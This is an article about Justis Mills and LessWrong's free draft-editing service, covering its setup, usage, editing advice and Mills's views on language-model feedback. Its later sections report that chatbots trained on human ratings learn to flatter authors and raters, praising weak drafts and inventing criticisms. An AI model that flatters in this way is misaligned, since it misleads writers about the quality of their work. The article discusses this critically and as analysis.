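# Justis Mills and the LessWrong Draft Feedback Service

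## What the service is and how it was set up

Through the LessWrong feedback service, users can get free comments on a draft before publishing it. LessWrong is a public forum for long posts about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and much writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) appears there. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum, pays for the service. To use it, a person normally needs 100 karma, a score based on other users' votes on their posts and comments. The help ranges from proofreading and copyediting to an opinion on whether the argument makes sense and whether it suits the forum.

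Nearly all of the service's help has come from Justis Mills, a professional editor who works for LessWrong on contract and posts there under his first name. The people who set up the service in 2021 intended it to be broader.

### The 2021 announcement

In *LessWrong is providing feedback and proofreading on drafts as a service*, published on 7 September 2021, Ruby (2021) explained on behalf of the site's team why many people hold a post back until they feel sure that it is correct and that readers will like it. They fear spotting a silly typo a day too late, watching a reader expose a fatal flaw within minutes, or getting no response at all. The team believed that these fears kept a lot of good ideas unpublished. Authors could always ask a friend to look over a draft, but they had to find one and use up some goodwill by asking. With a service open to anyone, they would not need to ask for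 a favour.

The team treated this as a guess about behaviour. When a commenter asked how good a reason they needed to request help, the team told them to request it on every post. It said it would be surprised if making writing easier didn't lead people to write more and better posts. The diagnosis only partly fitted at least one commenter, who had misjudged the forum's audience several times and broke into a cold sweat at each new post, but posted anyway.

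Any author with 100 karma could ask for whatever kind of feedback the draft needed, as often as they liked, for free. Staff reserved the right to prioritize requests, so a very heavy user might wait behind others. Authors who disliked the first round of comments could ask for a different kind. Posts from a personal blog also qualified if the author planned to put them on LessWrong too.

Ruby expected the choice of reader to depend on the request. A staff member or volunteer would do quick proofreads and sanity checks, while a paid professional would do thorough copyediting. For posts on subjects such as biology or AI, the team would find a specialist willing to comment. Good, reliable volunteers might eventually be paid. The announcement described this plan as a current guess that could change once the team saw what people asked for.

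The LessWrong post follows Amazon's "PR/FAQ" format, in which a team describes a product in a press release with a list of questions and answers, usually before building it. Press releases often quote happy customers, so the post includes invented quotations under the heading "Quotes (fictional)". The post says that the feature itself was real, but the quotations are not evidence of what any user thought.

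The announcement scored 295 points, more than any other LessWrong post that month. An editor bug had dropped some late changes, including a note that users didn't need a draft on LessWrong to get help, so a short follow-up soon supplied that information. Users could open Intercom, the site's chat window for contacting staff, and ask for help with an idea they had not begun to write up or a document hosted elsewhere, such as a Google Doc.

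### The argument over 100 karma

Commenters objected to the karma requirement at once. One, who had less than the required 100 karma, said that people who met the requirement had most likely already learned to write passably in public, so the service was a bonus for them. It excluded the readers who had never dared to post, for exactly the reasons the announcement gave. A second commenter thought feedback would most help people writing their first posts. This person had tried to write comments for every entrant in the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for work on alignment, and found it valuable for both the entrants and themselves.

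Other users disputed the premise. One, well past 100 karma, expected to use the service heavily and observed that even Paul Graham, the essayist and investor, thanks people who read his drafts. That is reasonable evidence that practised writers benefit from feedback, but it doesn't address the critics' question of who benefits more. The same user proposed a compromise: let people with less than 100 karma have a limited number of drafts reviewed, perhaps only one, and lift the limit when they reach 100. A newcomer liked the 100-karma requirement because it gave a definite target, as in a video game.

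The team justified the 100-karma minimum mainly by its limited capacity. It reasoned that people who have put little effort into the site or their draft far outnumber everyone else, so without a minimum most requests would come from them. The team wanted to keep the service for more dedicated users, "at least to begin with". It also considered the minimum low, since anyone could reach it by commenting alone. The team deliberately left users below the minimum a way to get feedback. They could message staff through Intercom, and the team member who replied expected to look at any draft and give at least some feedback, with more for drafts that looked likely to become decent posts. The announcement had already offered leniency to researchers and authors who had written extensively but were new to LessWrong.

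With that exception, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The remaining difference was between clicking a button and requesting special treatment, which matters to people who, according to the announcement, are reluctant to ask for favours. The capacity argument is harder to judge. LessWrong kept the bar at 100, and within eight months the service had spare capacity. This suggests that the team could have set a lower bar, though the bar itself may have kept the queue short.

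### From a planned roster to one editor

In the comments under the announcement, several readers offered to proofread. One, who had proofread a couple of thousand pages, suggested a different kind of service, an exchange in which users would tick a box to join a pool of reviewers and software would match drafts to reviewers by topic. Anyone who reviewed two or three posts would get two or three reviews in return. Another commenter worried that if staff read the drafts themselves, they would have less time to develop the website.

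The evidence for how the service was set up comes from a thread on the EA Forum, the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service*, Wise (2022) wrote that plenty of people wanted an occasional edit but found hiring an editor too much trouble. A colleague of hers had received about ten such enquiries in a year. Oliver Habryka, who founded the LessWrong team in 2017, replied on 29 April that LessWrong already did this for free. Two days later, Mills wrote that he was doing "~all the feedback requests" by then and still had spare capacity.

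In under eight months, the mix of staff, volunteers, copy editors and specialists had shrunk to one copy editor. Judging by his comment, the arrangement seems to have suited Mills because it brought him far more drafts than he could have found by advertising, and he didn't have to promote himself or bill dozens of separate clients. In Wise's thread, the user MichaelA made a similar case from the authors' side. He argued that if every author has to find an editor, vet them and agree terms, most of the effort is duplicated, whereas one organisation could do it once for everybody. He also raised a possible drawback, that such a service might give the impression that posts must be well written to be published, though he doubted it would. The service was free to authors, while another user in the thread offered to copyedit for $15 to $35 a page.

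The announcement had promised a domain expert to authors who wanted one, and a single generalist, however numerate, cannot replace a biologist on a point of biology. Mills says only that he can follow and usefully engage with most technical submissions. He also cites about a decade of editing "in this corner of the internet" and a literary review he once ran, which sent prompt, detailed comments on everything it received.

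The source for that last item dates from long before he had a feedback service to advertise. The review, *First Stop Fiction*, has since closed. It published stories of under 1,000 words and preferred them under 500. When the interview blog Six Questions For (2012) asked Mills whether he commented on the stories he rejected, he said "Invariably", and added that he also commented on the ones he accepted. He saw a submission as a person getting in touch, and felt he owed a reply. He acknowledged that journals receiving hundreds of stories a week could not do the same, but said he could. He also said that he was only one reader and that a writer who disliked his opinion was free to ignore it. Users of the feedback service are also free to discard all of his comments.

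Justis has also done other editing on subjects close to LessWrong's. In the comments on *PSA*, the May 2025 post in which he re-announced the service, one person said he had copyedited for Redwood, an AI safety research group, for 18 months. Another said he had worked for AIsafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk. He wrote the post mostly to explain a button that many users had been clicking without knowing that it connected them to a professional editor. He described the job as contract work, free to users and subsidised by LessWrong, and gave his motives as money and "love of the game". He was still doing the work in March 2026, according to a footnote in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, his post against letting large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) do one's writing.

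The subsidy comes out of the forum's general budget, which donors fund. When the service launched, the LessWrong team was asked where the money for proofreaders would come from and named two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Just over three weeks later, on 1 October 2021, the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). It then presented the forum as one of several projects meant to help humanity's future go well. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes grants of $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. By late 2025 Lightcone relied mainly on donations from individuals, and Habryka expected to shut it down if it could not raise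 $1.4 million for the following year. An editor's fees are presumably a small part of such sums, but they depend on the same donors.

### The EA Forum's services

The EA Forum offered feedback on drafts more than two years before LessWrong did. On 24 July 2019, Aaron Gertler (2019) offered to read anyone's post before publication, in *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*. Gertler moderated the EA Forum and worked as a writer and editor at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and he read drafts as part of his CEA job.

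Gertler offered some of the same help as LessWrong. He would comment on an idea before its author had written it up, suggest large changes, mark sentences he found unclear, and, with the author's permission, pass a draft on to people who knew the subject better. He rarely had time for a full copyedit. Authors emailed him a Google Doc, told him what they wanted to know, and set a deadline, made up if necessary, so that the draft would show up in his task list.

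Gertler set no minimum karma, and he helped people who had never posted as well as people with thousands of karma. When he surveyed his users in November 2020, about 16 months after he started, there were 70 of them. That is between four and five new people a month, far fewer than the LessWrong team feared, though an offer made in a single post and taken up by email is easier to overlook than a button in the editor. Of the 70, 39 replied, giving an average rating of 8.3 out of 10. That average is probably a little high, since he ran the survey himself and satisfied users are more likely to answer. Gertler published one complaint, about a slow first reply, and agreed with it.

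Gertler ran the service alone, so it ended when he left CEA in December 2021. In his closing note, he called it "widely-demanded", invited someone to take it over, and suggested that CEA might pay them. In the meantime, he referred authors to a Facebook group of volunteer editors. When Wise asked for a copyediting service in April 2022, the EA Forum had been without Gertler's for more than four months.

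By 2025 Mills was also providing the service on the EA Forum. On 15 May, in a version of his LessWrong post adapted for that forum, he described slightly different terms. Users needed 200 karma, and the subsidy came from Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that had long been CEA's legal home. Demand seems to have been lower there. He wrote that "many people" click the button on LessWrong, whereas "occasionally, someone" does on the EA Forum. The number of requests alone therefore doesn't easily explain why the EA Forum required more karma.

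According to a note at the end of Mills's post, anyone could send questions or drafts to the EA Forum's staff, whatever their karma, though the staff might take longer than Mills and go into less detail.

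## How a draft is requested, edited and returned

Any user above the karma threshold sees a feedback button at the bottom of LessWrong's post editor. In May 2025, Justis Mills described it as "a summon Justis button". Clicking it opens an Intercom chat with a stock greeting, and Mills then asks what sort of feedback the author would like.

Authors choose which kinds of help Mills gives, and they can ask for all of them. In LessWrong's standard editor, he can comment on particular passages and suggest changes directly in the text. He doesn't offer inline comments in the Markdown editor, where authors format text with typed symbols such as asterisks. When the service launched, the site had no inline comments, so the team expected to copy most drafts into Google Docs. On the EA Forum, authors must also share the draft with Mills's account or send him a link to a Google Doc.

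Mills also writes what he calls detailed narrative feedback in the chat, unless the author has told him not to. This lets him discuss problems that don't belong to any one sentence, such as an argument in the wrong order. The author can ask questions in the chat too, as at least one user did while Mills was working on a draft. The author can then adopt all, some or none of the suggestions.

Mills aims to send his feedback within about a day. The 2021 announcement gave waits of a day or two for staff, a variable time for the copy editor and possibly longer for an outside specialist, so the move to one editor made the stated wait shorter and easier to predict. Authors probably have the best chance of an immediate answer in the evening, US Eastern time, and the worst in the middle of the night.

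The rules are loose, and Mills thinks users worry about them too much. He sets no fixed limit on requests. In the service's first four years, one person asked for too much, and the penalty for doing so is a request to slow down. Users can submit a whole sequence (LessWrong's name for a series of connected posts), one post at a time or in a batch. They can also ask for help with a piece they have a specific reason not to post on LessWrong, such as an op-ed or an academic paper, if it is plainly relevant to the forum. Mills and the team decide these requests case by case.

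Authors request feedback with an accidental click "all the time". If they tell Mills, he won't read the draft. He likes being credited but doesn't require it, and most authors don't credit him. If an author leaves him out, he won't mention that he gave feedback on the post. Readers therefore can't tell whether he worked on a post that doesn't credit him, and nobody outside the service can count the posts he has edited.

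Documents written outside LessWrong need a workaround. In 2021, the team told authors in a follow-up post, *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*, to open Intercom themselves and ask. Once Mills was handling nearly all the requests, Lightcone's staff had to forward him the messages sent through this general chat window. In August 2023, one user published a checklist that includes a faster method. The author opens an empty LessWrong post, types in the title, pastes a link to the Google Doc and presses the feedback button, which reaches Mills directly. The same user repeats their own copyediting checks afterwards if the draft has changed, to catch new typos.

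### Where the process broke

The button depended on Intercom, a chat window that LessWrong users can hide in their settings. After the 2021 launch, one user who had hidden it clicked the button and nothing happened. The browser logged an error related to the missing chat window, and the button worked once the user turned Intercom back on.

Another user with the same problem saw the page reload without explanation. Unsure whether the request had gone through, they checked for notifications and emails for a few days and searched the site for information about the process. They suggested that the site show a warning next to the button when a user has Intercom turned off, and ideally disable the button too. The team's follow-up post had told such users to turn Intercom back on or send an email, but that only helped people who read the post.

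The button also failed on some phones. A user who often wrote posts in Safari on an iPhone found that pressing it only saved the draft. This user didn't know what the button was supposed to do and had been publishing posts anyway. A Firefox user described the same fault, which a later commenter in the thread attributed to zooming in too far. Zooming in far often switches a page to its small-screen layout, so the two failures may have had the same cause.

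A handful of complaints isn't enough to show how often the button failed, but in each case the site gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. That is a bad fault in a service meant for people who are already reluctant to ask for help, because they could easily have taken the lack of a reply for a refusal.

Even when the button worked, it startled people who weren't expecting a live editor, an effect Mills compares to a jump scare. One commenter proposed a screen explaining the button, shown at least the first time each user clicked it. Mills's 2025 post partly served the same purpose, but only for people who happened to see it. Several commenters thanked him because they hadn't known the service existed.

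### After the new post editor of March 2026

In March 2026, LessWrong introduced a new post editor. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* says the team rearranged much of the page and put all the settings into panels that stay hidden until the author opens them. It doesn't mention the feedback button, so it is unclear whether the new editor still has it.

The service could have continued either way. Drafts begun before the change stayed in the old editor. The new one still supports inline comments and suggested edits, which Mills relies on, and also lets authors invite AI agents to make them. The team still used Intercom for bug reports, and one team member suggested that authors could use it to ask staff about a heavily AI-edited post before publishing. While testing an earlier version of the editor, the team had said that it was broadly trying to keep existing features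 and that anything missing might be an oversight. If the button did disappear, that may have been an accident, and users could still have asked for feedback through Intercom.

The latest evidence that the service was running is a footnote in Mills's *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, from the same month. In it, he says he uses his own judgment for this work and doesn't use LLMs to make edits. A moderator cited the post in the comments on the new editor, so the two probably appeared close together. It is uncertain whether the service lasted long after the change or was still running in late 2026.

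### What the editor looks for

By April 2022, Mills had handled enough requests for proofreading and clarity to notice recurring faults. He described four of them in *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users*, starting with the one he was most confident about. The guide is for authors editing their own work. It deals with sentences, so it covers only part of what he does when asked for feedback on a whole argument. Mills wrote all the sample passages himself and didn't vouch for the claims in them.

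Mills was most confident in his advice about the word "this". Many sentences on LessWrong begin with it, and it could often refer to several things. In one sample, prominent people have shortened their timelines (their estimates of how long it will take to build very powerful AI) because major advances keep coming. The next sentence begins "This is especially worrying". "This" could mean the advances or the new estimates. A comparison later in the sentence suggests it means the estimates, but by then the reader has had to stop and work it out.

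An unclear "this" can make it impossible to tell what the author meant. Milder cases take only a few seconds each to work out, but the effort adds up over a whole post, and an overloaded reader may start skimming without noticing. Mills considers overuse of "this" the biggest reason that drafts seem vague, as if the author weren't quite sure what they were saying. He suggests searching the draft for "this" and "that" and putting in the noun wherever the meaning is unclear. He found a stray "this" in his own guide while editing it.

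The second fault is hedging out of habit. Mills approves of LessWrong's concern for accuracy, but thinks that writers who learn to see hedging as a sign of responsibility end up hedging far too much. He treats the habit as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In his sample about insect suffering, the writer says "it may be that" and then "I believe it could" about the same claim. Taken literally, this wording means the writer is speculating about their own beliefs, which they could simply report.

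Mills advises authors to hedge exactly as much as their uncertainty requires, and never to hedge the same claim twice in the same way. Unlike the usual writing guides, he doesn't want them to state a guess as a fact. His corrected sentence keeps both "I believe" and "might", which a strict reader could say breaks his own rule, but it is much easier to follow than the original.

Mills's third target is the run-on sentence. He has some sympathy for people who write them, since the ideas are often complicated, but he suspects that many are also imitating popular LessWrong authors whose style is breathless and has little punctuation. He thinks the style works for skilled writers but is dangerous for beginners. Readers who hear the words in their heads, as he does, find very long sentences hard to parse. Writers get lost in them too, and their thinking becomes sloppier.

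His sample sentence, which is about 50 words long, concerns mesa-optimizers. Training a model is a search for a system that performs well, and the training process is called the "outer" optimizer. The system it finds may itself be an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, with goals that differ from the ones its developers intended. The sentence makes three claims: mesa-optimizers are a worry even if the outer optimizer is myopic (optimizes only for short-term results), nobody has a promising solution, and interpretability tools, which help researchers see what is going on inside a model, could help.

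Mills splits the sentence into three, using nearly 70 words in total. Some of the extra words explain that a myopic training process might still produce a mesa-optimizer that isn't myopic, a step the original left out. Readers can now dispute that step separately from the claim about interpretability. Mills recommends that authors make such changes themselves, because an outside editor may lack the boldness or the time to replace whole sentences.

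Mills's last piece of advice is to use more links, images, examples and commas. Posts on LessWrong often assume a lot of background knowledge, and newcomers may give up when they meet too many unfamiliar terms. Experienced readers may also understand a term differently from the author. Mills had seen people use "Goodhart" both for the law about measures and for the more drastic idea that stated and intended goals diverge dangerously in extreme conditions. He advises authors to write for people who know significantly less than their real audience. Links and examples give those people another way to understand the point, and commas show where each part of a sentence ends.

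Mills illustrates the advice with a sentence declaring that it is past time for someone to "pull the fire alarm". In the essay that introduced the term to discussions of AI, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to react to a danger at once. Mills first adds a comma and a link to the essay. He then observes that an author looking for the link might realise they had misused the term, because the essay's point is that there is no fire alarm for AI. In his final version, he drops the metaphor and writes that everyone should by now know that artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's, is dangerously close, and that it isn't clear how best to tell the top labs, governments and the public.

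Authors who struggle to replace a term with their own words may also discover that they never had a clear meaning in mind. Mills calls that confusion, and noticing it, "a feature, not a bug".

The following sentence, invented for illustration, has all four faults:

> Developers often train models on human ratings, and the models sometimes learn to flatter the raters. This might mean that reward hacking will get worse as models improve, so I suspect we may need scalable oversight.

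"This" could refer to the use of ratings or to the flattery. If the author meant the flattery, the first edit replaces "this" with the noun, giving "the flattery might possibly mean that reward hacking could potentially get worse".

The second repair keeps only one hedge for each of the author's two doubts, which are whether reward hacking will get worse and whether scalable oversight is necessary. The end of the sentence becomes "the flattery means that reward hacking may get worse as models improve so I suspect we need scalable oversight". "Sometimes" stays because it shows how often models learn to flatter.

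Splitting the sentence, the third repair, reveals a missing reason. Flattery today doesn't by itself show that anything will get worse, so the author has to explain why better models would make the problem more serious. The fourth repair adds commas, an example and explanations of the two technical terms:

Developers often train models on human ratings, and the models sometimes learn to flatter the raters, for instance by praising a weak essay. Flattery is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the job well. Reward hacking may get worse as models improve, because a more capable model can better predict what a rater wants to hear. I suspect we need scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not check unaided.

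In a real post, the author would also link both terms to fuller explanations. The new version is about twice as long, and a specialist might find some of it unnecessary.

Mills warns readers to "reverse advice as necessary", since some people have the opposite fault. An author who presents guesses as facts needs more hedges, and one whose sentences are all short may need to join some of them. The drawback of the advice about "this" is that putting the noun back in repeats it. Another LessWrong user, who checks drafts both for vague pronouns and for words repeated too close together, remarked that the two checks lead to nearly opposite edits.

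Rewriting for clarity can also change a sentence's meaning. In the guide's final sample, the writer thinks the general consensus is that none of several approaches to AI safety looks particularly promising yet. Mills rewrites this to say there is no consensus that any of them is especially promising. The original means that researchers agree, but the rewrite would be true even if they were sharply divided. Mills says the new version is easier to disagree with, but an author who meant the original claim should reject the edit.

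## How much the service was used and how users judged it

On the last night of April 2022, Mills wrote in Wise's thread on copyediting that he had copyedited 32 posts through LessWrong that month. He said this was more than usual, "but not by too much".

Lightcone counted about 30,000 new posts on LessWrong between 2017 and late 2024, or a little over 300 a month. Compared with that average, Mills worked on about one post in ten. The real share was probably smaller, because the site was busier in 2022 than in its early years and some edited drafts were never published. The 30,000 posts contained about 50 million words, an average of nearly 1,700 each. If the edited drafts were typical, Mills edited about 53,000 words in April. A professional editor could do that and still have time to spare, as Mills said he had.

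At April's rate of 32 drafts a month, the service would handle 384 a year. April was a busy month, though, so 25 to 30 drafts may be a fairer guess for a normal one. That makes 300 to 360 a year, and roughly 900 to 1,100 over the 37 months from that April to May 2025. I would not put much weight on these totals.

The figures rest on one editor's count for one month, which he mentioned partly because it was high. They may also leave out drafts on which he gave an opinion without copyediting. Demand could have changed a lot in three years, too. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some authors presumably began asking it for feedback instead, while activity on LessWrong rose to a peak in 2023.

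Justis mentioned in May 2025 that users had been asked to slow down only once in four years. This suggests that heavy use was rare, but it is little evidence of how many drafts were submitted in total, since even a thousand people with one draft each would not have prompted such a request. Justis wrote in *PSA EA Forum Feedback Service* that nobody on the EA Forum had been asked to slow down, which is unsurprising because people there seldom clicked the feedback button.

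Lightcone's fundraising posts describe its other work in great detail but don't provide the missing information. Under the late 2024 post, Habryka broke down a projected budget of $4.45 million. Lightcone expected to spend $1.4 million on six core staff, $330,000 on software and accounting staff, $120,000 on hosting and subscriptions, and the rest on Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley. His table has no line for an editor. The December 2025 post is almost 15,000 words long and includes neither a count of drafts nor a cost for the service.

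At 250 words a page, April's 53,000 words come to about 210 pages. At the $15 to $35 a page charged by the user in Wise's thread, they would have cost very roughly $3,200 to $7,500. Mills's actual fee could be quite different, but even if Lightcone paid that much every month for a year, the total would be at most about 2% of its budget and easy to leave out of a summary.

Lightcone kept paying for the feedback service when money was short. The charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had been one of Lightcone's main backers. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, and by late 2024 it had cut core salaries by half on average. The service was still running in May 2025. This is some evidence that the service was worth paying for, since Lightcone is better placed than anyone else to judge, though cutting a small contract wouldn't have saved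 much.

### What users praised

In April 2022, a user named Austin recommended the service in Wise's thread. He said Mills had given him excellent feedback on everything from formatting to ideas, and he remembered getting it in less than 48 hours. Mills joined the thread about 13 hours later and said he did sometimes take close to 48. Austin's comment is stronger evidence than most of the praise because he left it on a post Mills hadn't written, before Mills joined the discussion.

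Other users said the editing had changed how they write. Under Justis's 2025 post, one said his constant reminders to specify what "this", "that" and "things" referred to had made their writing 10% clearer. Another agreed and described a "Shoulder Justis", an imagined editor who nags them about the same words. A commenter on *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* also mentioned a Shoulder Justis, and called replacing vague pronouns with nouns perhaps the most legible improvement in their writing in years.

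The 10% is a figure of speech, since nobody measured anything. But the comments are specific, and they mention the same habit, the one Mills was most confident about correcting. It is therefore fairly plausible that at least some users learned the correction from him and kept applying it. Another commenter said Mills had pointed out several mistakes they tended to make, so they expected the feedback to improve all their later writing as well as that post.

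The comments from organisations are less detailed. Someone from Redwood called Mills very helpful on "a bunch of" its content, and someone from AIsafety.info planned to use him more. Redwood's repeat work with him over 18 months is better evidence than a thank-you after a single draft. It isn't clear whether either organisation used the free service or hired him separately.

In 2021, a commenter on the announcement rated the feedback LessWrong's staff had given on a post at about the 95th percentile of all the feedback they had ever received, at school, at work or in private. Mills did not give that feedback, so the rating is not evidence of the quality of Mills's work.

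Credits in published posts would be a useful check because they aren't replies to an advertisement, but most authors don't credit Mills. *Contain and verify*, a post on AI competition between the US and China, may be an exception. It appeared a week after Mills's announcement and links to it, possibly as thanks, but the link doesn't establish that he edited the post.

### Reasons to discount the praise

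Most of these comments are under posts in which Mills was offering his services. People who liked his work had an obvious reason to say so there, while people who didn't could just stop using the free service. Six comments under the 2025 post describe using his editing, and all are favourable. If he had edited around a thousand drafts by then, six comments are a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample.

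However, LessWrong users objected to the karma requirement and reported the broken button in some detail, so the absence of similar complaints about the editing is mildly encouraging. Mills also wrote in *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* that most users seemed satisfied and came back with more requests, a view he labelled "biased". A figure for how many came back would be more informative than any of the testimonials. Gertler sent his EA Forum users a survey, but neither Mills nor Lightcone seems to have published an equivalent.

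The little criticism there is concerns Mills's general advice. One reader objected to his recommendation that authors use more links. Mills largely conceded the point and said the objection was part of the reason he had so little confidence in that tip. He prefers a link to no explanation at all, but thinks authors should summarise a term in their own words if it is central to the post.

Mills has also written about how seeing himself as a good editor affects him. His essay *A Pitfall of "Expertise"* came out on 5 September 2025 and had 21 points and seven comments on LessWrong's *Expertise (topic)* page. He begins by saying that he thinks he is an excellent editor. As a result, he says, he feels confident when pitching his skills, but he feels worse when he learns he has failed at an editing task than when he fails at something else.

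In a later comment, Mills said the problem goes away as soon as he notices it in a particular case. He mostly tries not to think of himself as an expert, but he believes being a professional creates "weird psychological incentives". This is a reason to want evidence from someone other than Mills, since a person who finds failure especially painful may be slower to see it.

In Wise's thread, MichaelA proposed a central editing service but wondered whether a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities) would show that the benefits were too small to bother with. He thought this was worth checking, but nobody in the thread tried it.

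Lightcone's traffic figures allow a crude estimate of how much reading time editing saves. Lightcone counted about 70 million visits to posts between 2017 and 2024, or about 2,300 for each new post. It also reported 20 million views and 12 million minutes of engagement a year, which is 36 seconds a view. An average post therefore gets about 23 hours of reading in total. If editing let people read it 10% faster, using the commenter's number in a way they didn't intend, readers would save a little over two hours in total.

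Editing an average post and dealing with the suggestions could easily take that long. Counting only reading time, the service might save about as much time as it takes on an average post, much more on a popular one, and less on the many that few people open. This calculation leaves out readers who would have misunderstood the unedited version or given up on it, and helping them is probably the better reason to have an editor.

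### More posts and better posts

In 2021, the team hoped that easier feedback would lead people to write more and better posts. The total number of posts can't show whether it did, because about thirty edited drafts a month would be too few to notice among much larger changes in site activity. Lightcone attributed much of the 2023 peak in activity to the launch of ChatGPT and to two widely read pieces by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong. By December 2025, Lightcone reported that the amount of new content had more than tripled, but much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing.

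Individual cases could still show that feedback got someone to publish, but in the most detailed one it had not. A user who commented on Justis's 2025 post had received exactly the kind of feedback they wanted, which led to a series of realisations about what else to change. Then other things came up and the draft was still unpublished, so for the team's purposes the feedback had produced no post. The user still endorsed the service, which was reasonable because they had learned something from it.

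Quality is easier to test, and Lightcone has made a similar comparison for another project. In November 2025 it hosted Inkhaven, a residency at which 41 writers had to publish a blog post every day. Lightcone counted 212 posts by Inkhaven authors among the 748 on LessWrong that month. Those posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for the rest, and made up 11 of the top 20. Lightcone cited this as evidence that their average quality was higher, despite the daily deadline.

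Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for edited and unedited drafts. A simple one would mislead, because authors who ask for feedback may be more careful or less confident than others, and karma also depends on the topic and on how well known the author is. Comparing edited and unedited posts by the same person would account for some of these differences. Offering an edit to a random half of willing authors would account for more of them, but LessWrong would have to turn people away from a service that has usually had room for them.

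Better posts also need criticism from people who know the subject, and Lightcone's remarks suggest that writers still weren't getting enough of it. From mid-2021, more and more users told Lightcone in interviews that difficulty finding collaborators and getting good, detailed feedback held them back more than any missing website feature. Lightcone responded mainly by providing places for people to meet, first an office in Berkeley and then Lighthaven. In late 2024 it still listed a better review system for alignment research among the things it would build with more money. Habryka wanted more people to criticise research closely, suggest improvements and try to replicate results, and he thought the field gave them very little incentive to do so.

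## Human editing compared with language models

When Justis re-announced the service in May 2025, he addressed the question "Couldn't I just use an LLM?" He said people could, and that he tended to run his own blog posts past several models. But he found them bad at catching subtler inconsistencies, and said their rewording "for clarity" often changed the author's meaning and almost always pulled the prose toward the models' style. He thought good human editors were still better, though he acknowledged his bias. Since his help was free, he suggested that authors try both and use whatever combination they preferred.

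The LessWrong team, whose members don't edit for a living, supports some of this. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which explains the team's 2026 rules on AI writing, it complained that LLM edits often add qualifiers and swap words in ways that alter a claim, and that writers miss the changes because they skim typical LLM prose. Human editors change meanings too, as Mills did with the claim about consensus in his 2022 guide. Nobody seems to have given the same drafts to Mills and to a model and compared the errors each found, so his claim about inconsistencies rests on his own experience with the models of early 2025.

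### Why Mills distrusts a model's verdict

In July 2025 a LessWrong moderator, Raemon, wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting much the same post. Each user described discovering an emergent, recursive process while talking to an LLM, usually in prose that looked AI-generated. A colleague gave figures averaging nearer eight a day for the previous month, up from less than one. Raemon asked for an essay that might talk these users out of their belief, and Mills wrote *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*. Part of the essay applies to anyone who asks a model what it thinks of their draft.

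The argument starts with how developers build chatbots. A language model first learns to predict how a passage of text will continue, which makes it very good at inferring things about an author from small clues. Developers then train it to play a helpful character, largely by having people or other models rate its replies. In some areas, such as maths, they can reward correct answers instead. But essays have no answer key for insight, so the training rewards whatever the raters like. The resulting model can infer what a particular author hopes to hear and has learned to say it.

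Mills concludes that a model's enthusiasm is "totally uncorrelated" with the quality of the ideas. He doesn't think asking for brutal honesty helps, because the model then infers that the author wants harshness. Someone with one strong draft and one weak one would get praise for both or harsh criticism of both, and still wouldn't know which to publish.

"Totally uncorrelated" is probably too strong. Mills also says that a model will rate anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10 as "good", which implies that it can at least distinguish the very worst work. He planned to show the essay to a few LLMs, expecting flattery and invented criticisms but hoping they would catch some real typos and lazy inferences. This suggests the narrower and more plausible view that a model can point out particular faults for the author to check, but its overall verdict is worth little.

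How a writer asks for feedback may also matter. A commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy on AI writing asked GPT-4.5 what a certain kind of alignment researcher might think of a draft. The commenter reported that the post was now much better and still unpublished. The improvement is only the commenter's own judgment, but merely flattering feedback would presumably have encouraged them to publish.

A human editor can also be tempted to flatter authors, especially if he wants them to come back. Mills has less reason to do this than most editors, since his pay comes from LessWrong rather than from the authors.

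### The argument against LLM prose

In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (March 2026), Mills discusses authors who let a model write the text itself. His first premise is that clear prose is evidence of clear thought. When people write about something they don't understand, the prose is a mess until they sort out the idea, so a reader who finds clear prose can assume that somebody has done some thinking.

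His second premise is that LLMs break this connection. If an author asks Claude to put a vague idea into words, Claude will write clearly anyway. If the author asks for citations and no good ones exist, it will link to poor ones as though they were authoritative. If the author asks it to find flaws in a muddled argument, it will make some up, and the author will add hedges in response. The finished post has sources and plenty of caveats but no careful thought behind it.

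Suppose, for illustration, that careful thinkers write clearly 60% of the time and muddled thinkers 10% of the time. Clear prose then multiplies the odds that its author is a careful thinker by six. If both groups use a language model that writes clearly 95% of the time for either of them, readers can no longer use clear prose to tell the groups apart.

Commenters questioned the first premise. One found that the more they had thought about a subject, the messier their writing about it became. Mills replied that a clear idea may well come out badly, because writing is hard, but maintained that an unclear idea produces a mess. When a draft isn't working, the thinking may be unfinished, and authors who go straight to an LLM for clarification tend to forget this. Another commenter remembered English class as training in saying nothing in flowery language. That is a better objection, since it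 means people could write fluently without a clear idea long before LLMs, so fluent writing and clear ideas were never as closely connected as Mills suggests.

The third premise is that readers notice LLM prose and leave. Mills says he stops reading it much sooner than he would a post with typos, broken English or politics he dislikes. The signs he looks for include lists with bold headers, clipped asides in parentheses and a dramatic contrast every few sentences. He also finds such prose tedious to read. He admits that a half-generated post might contain a careful idea, but he doesn't think it's worth checking.

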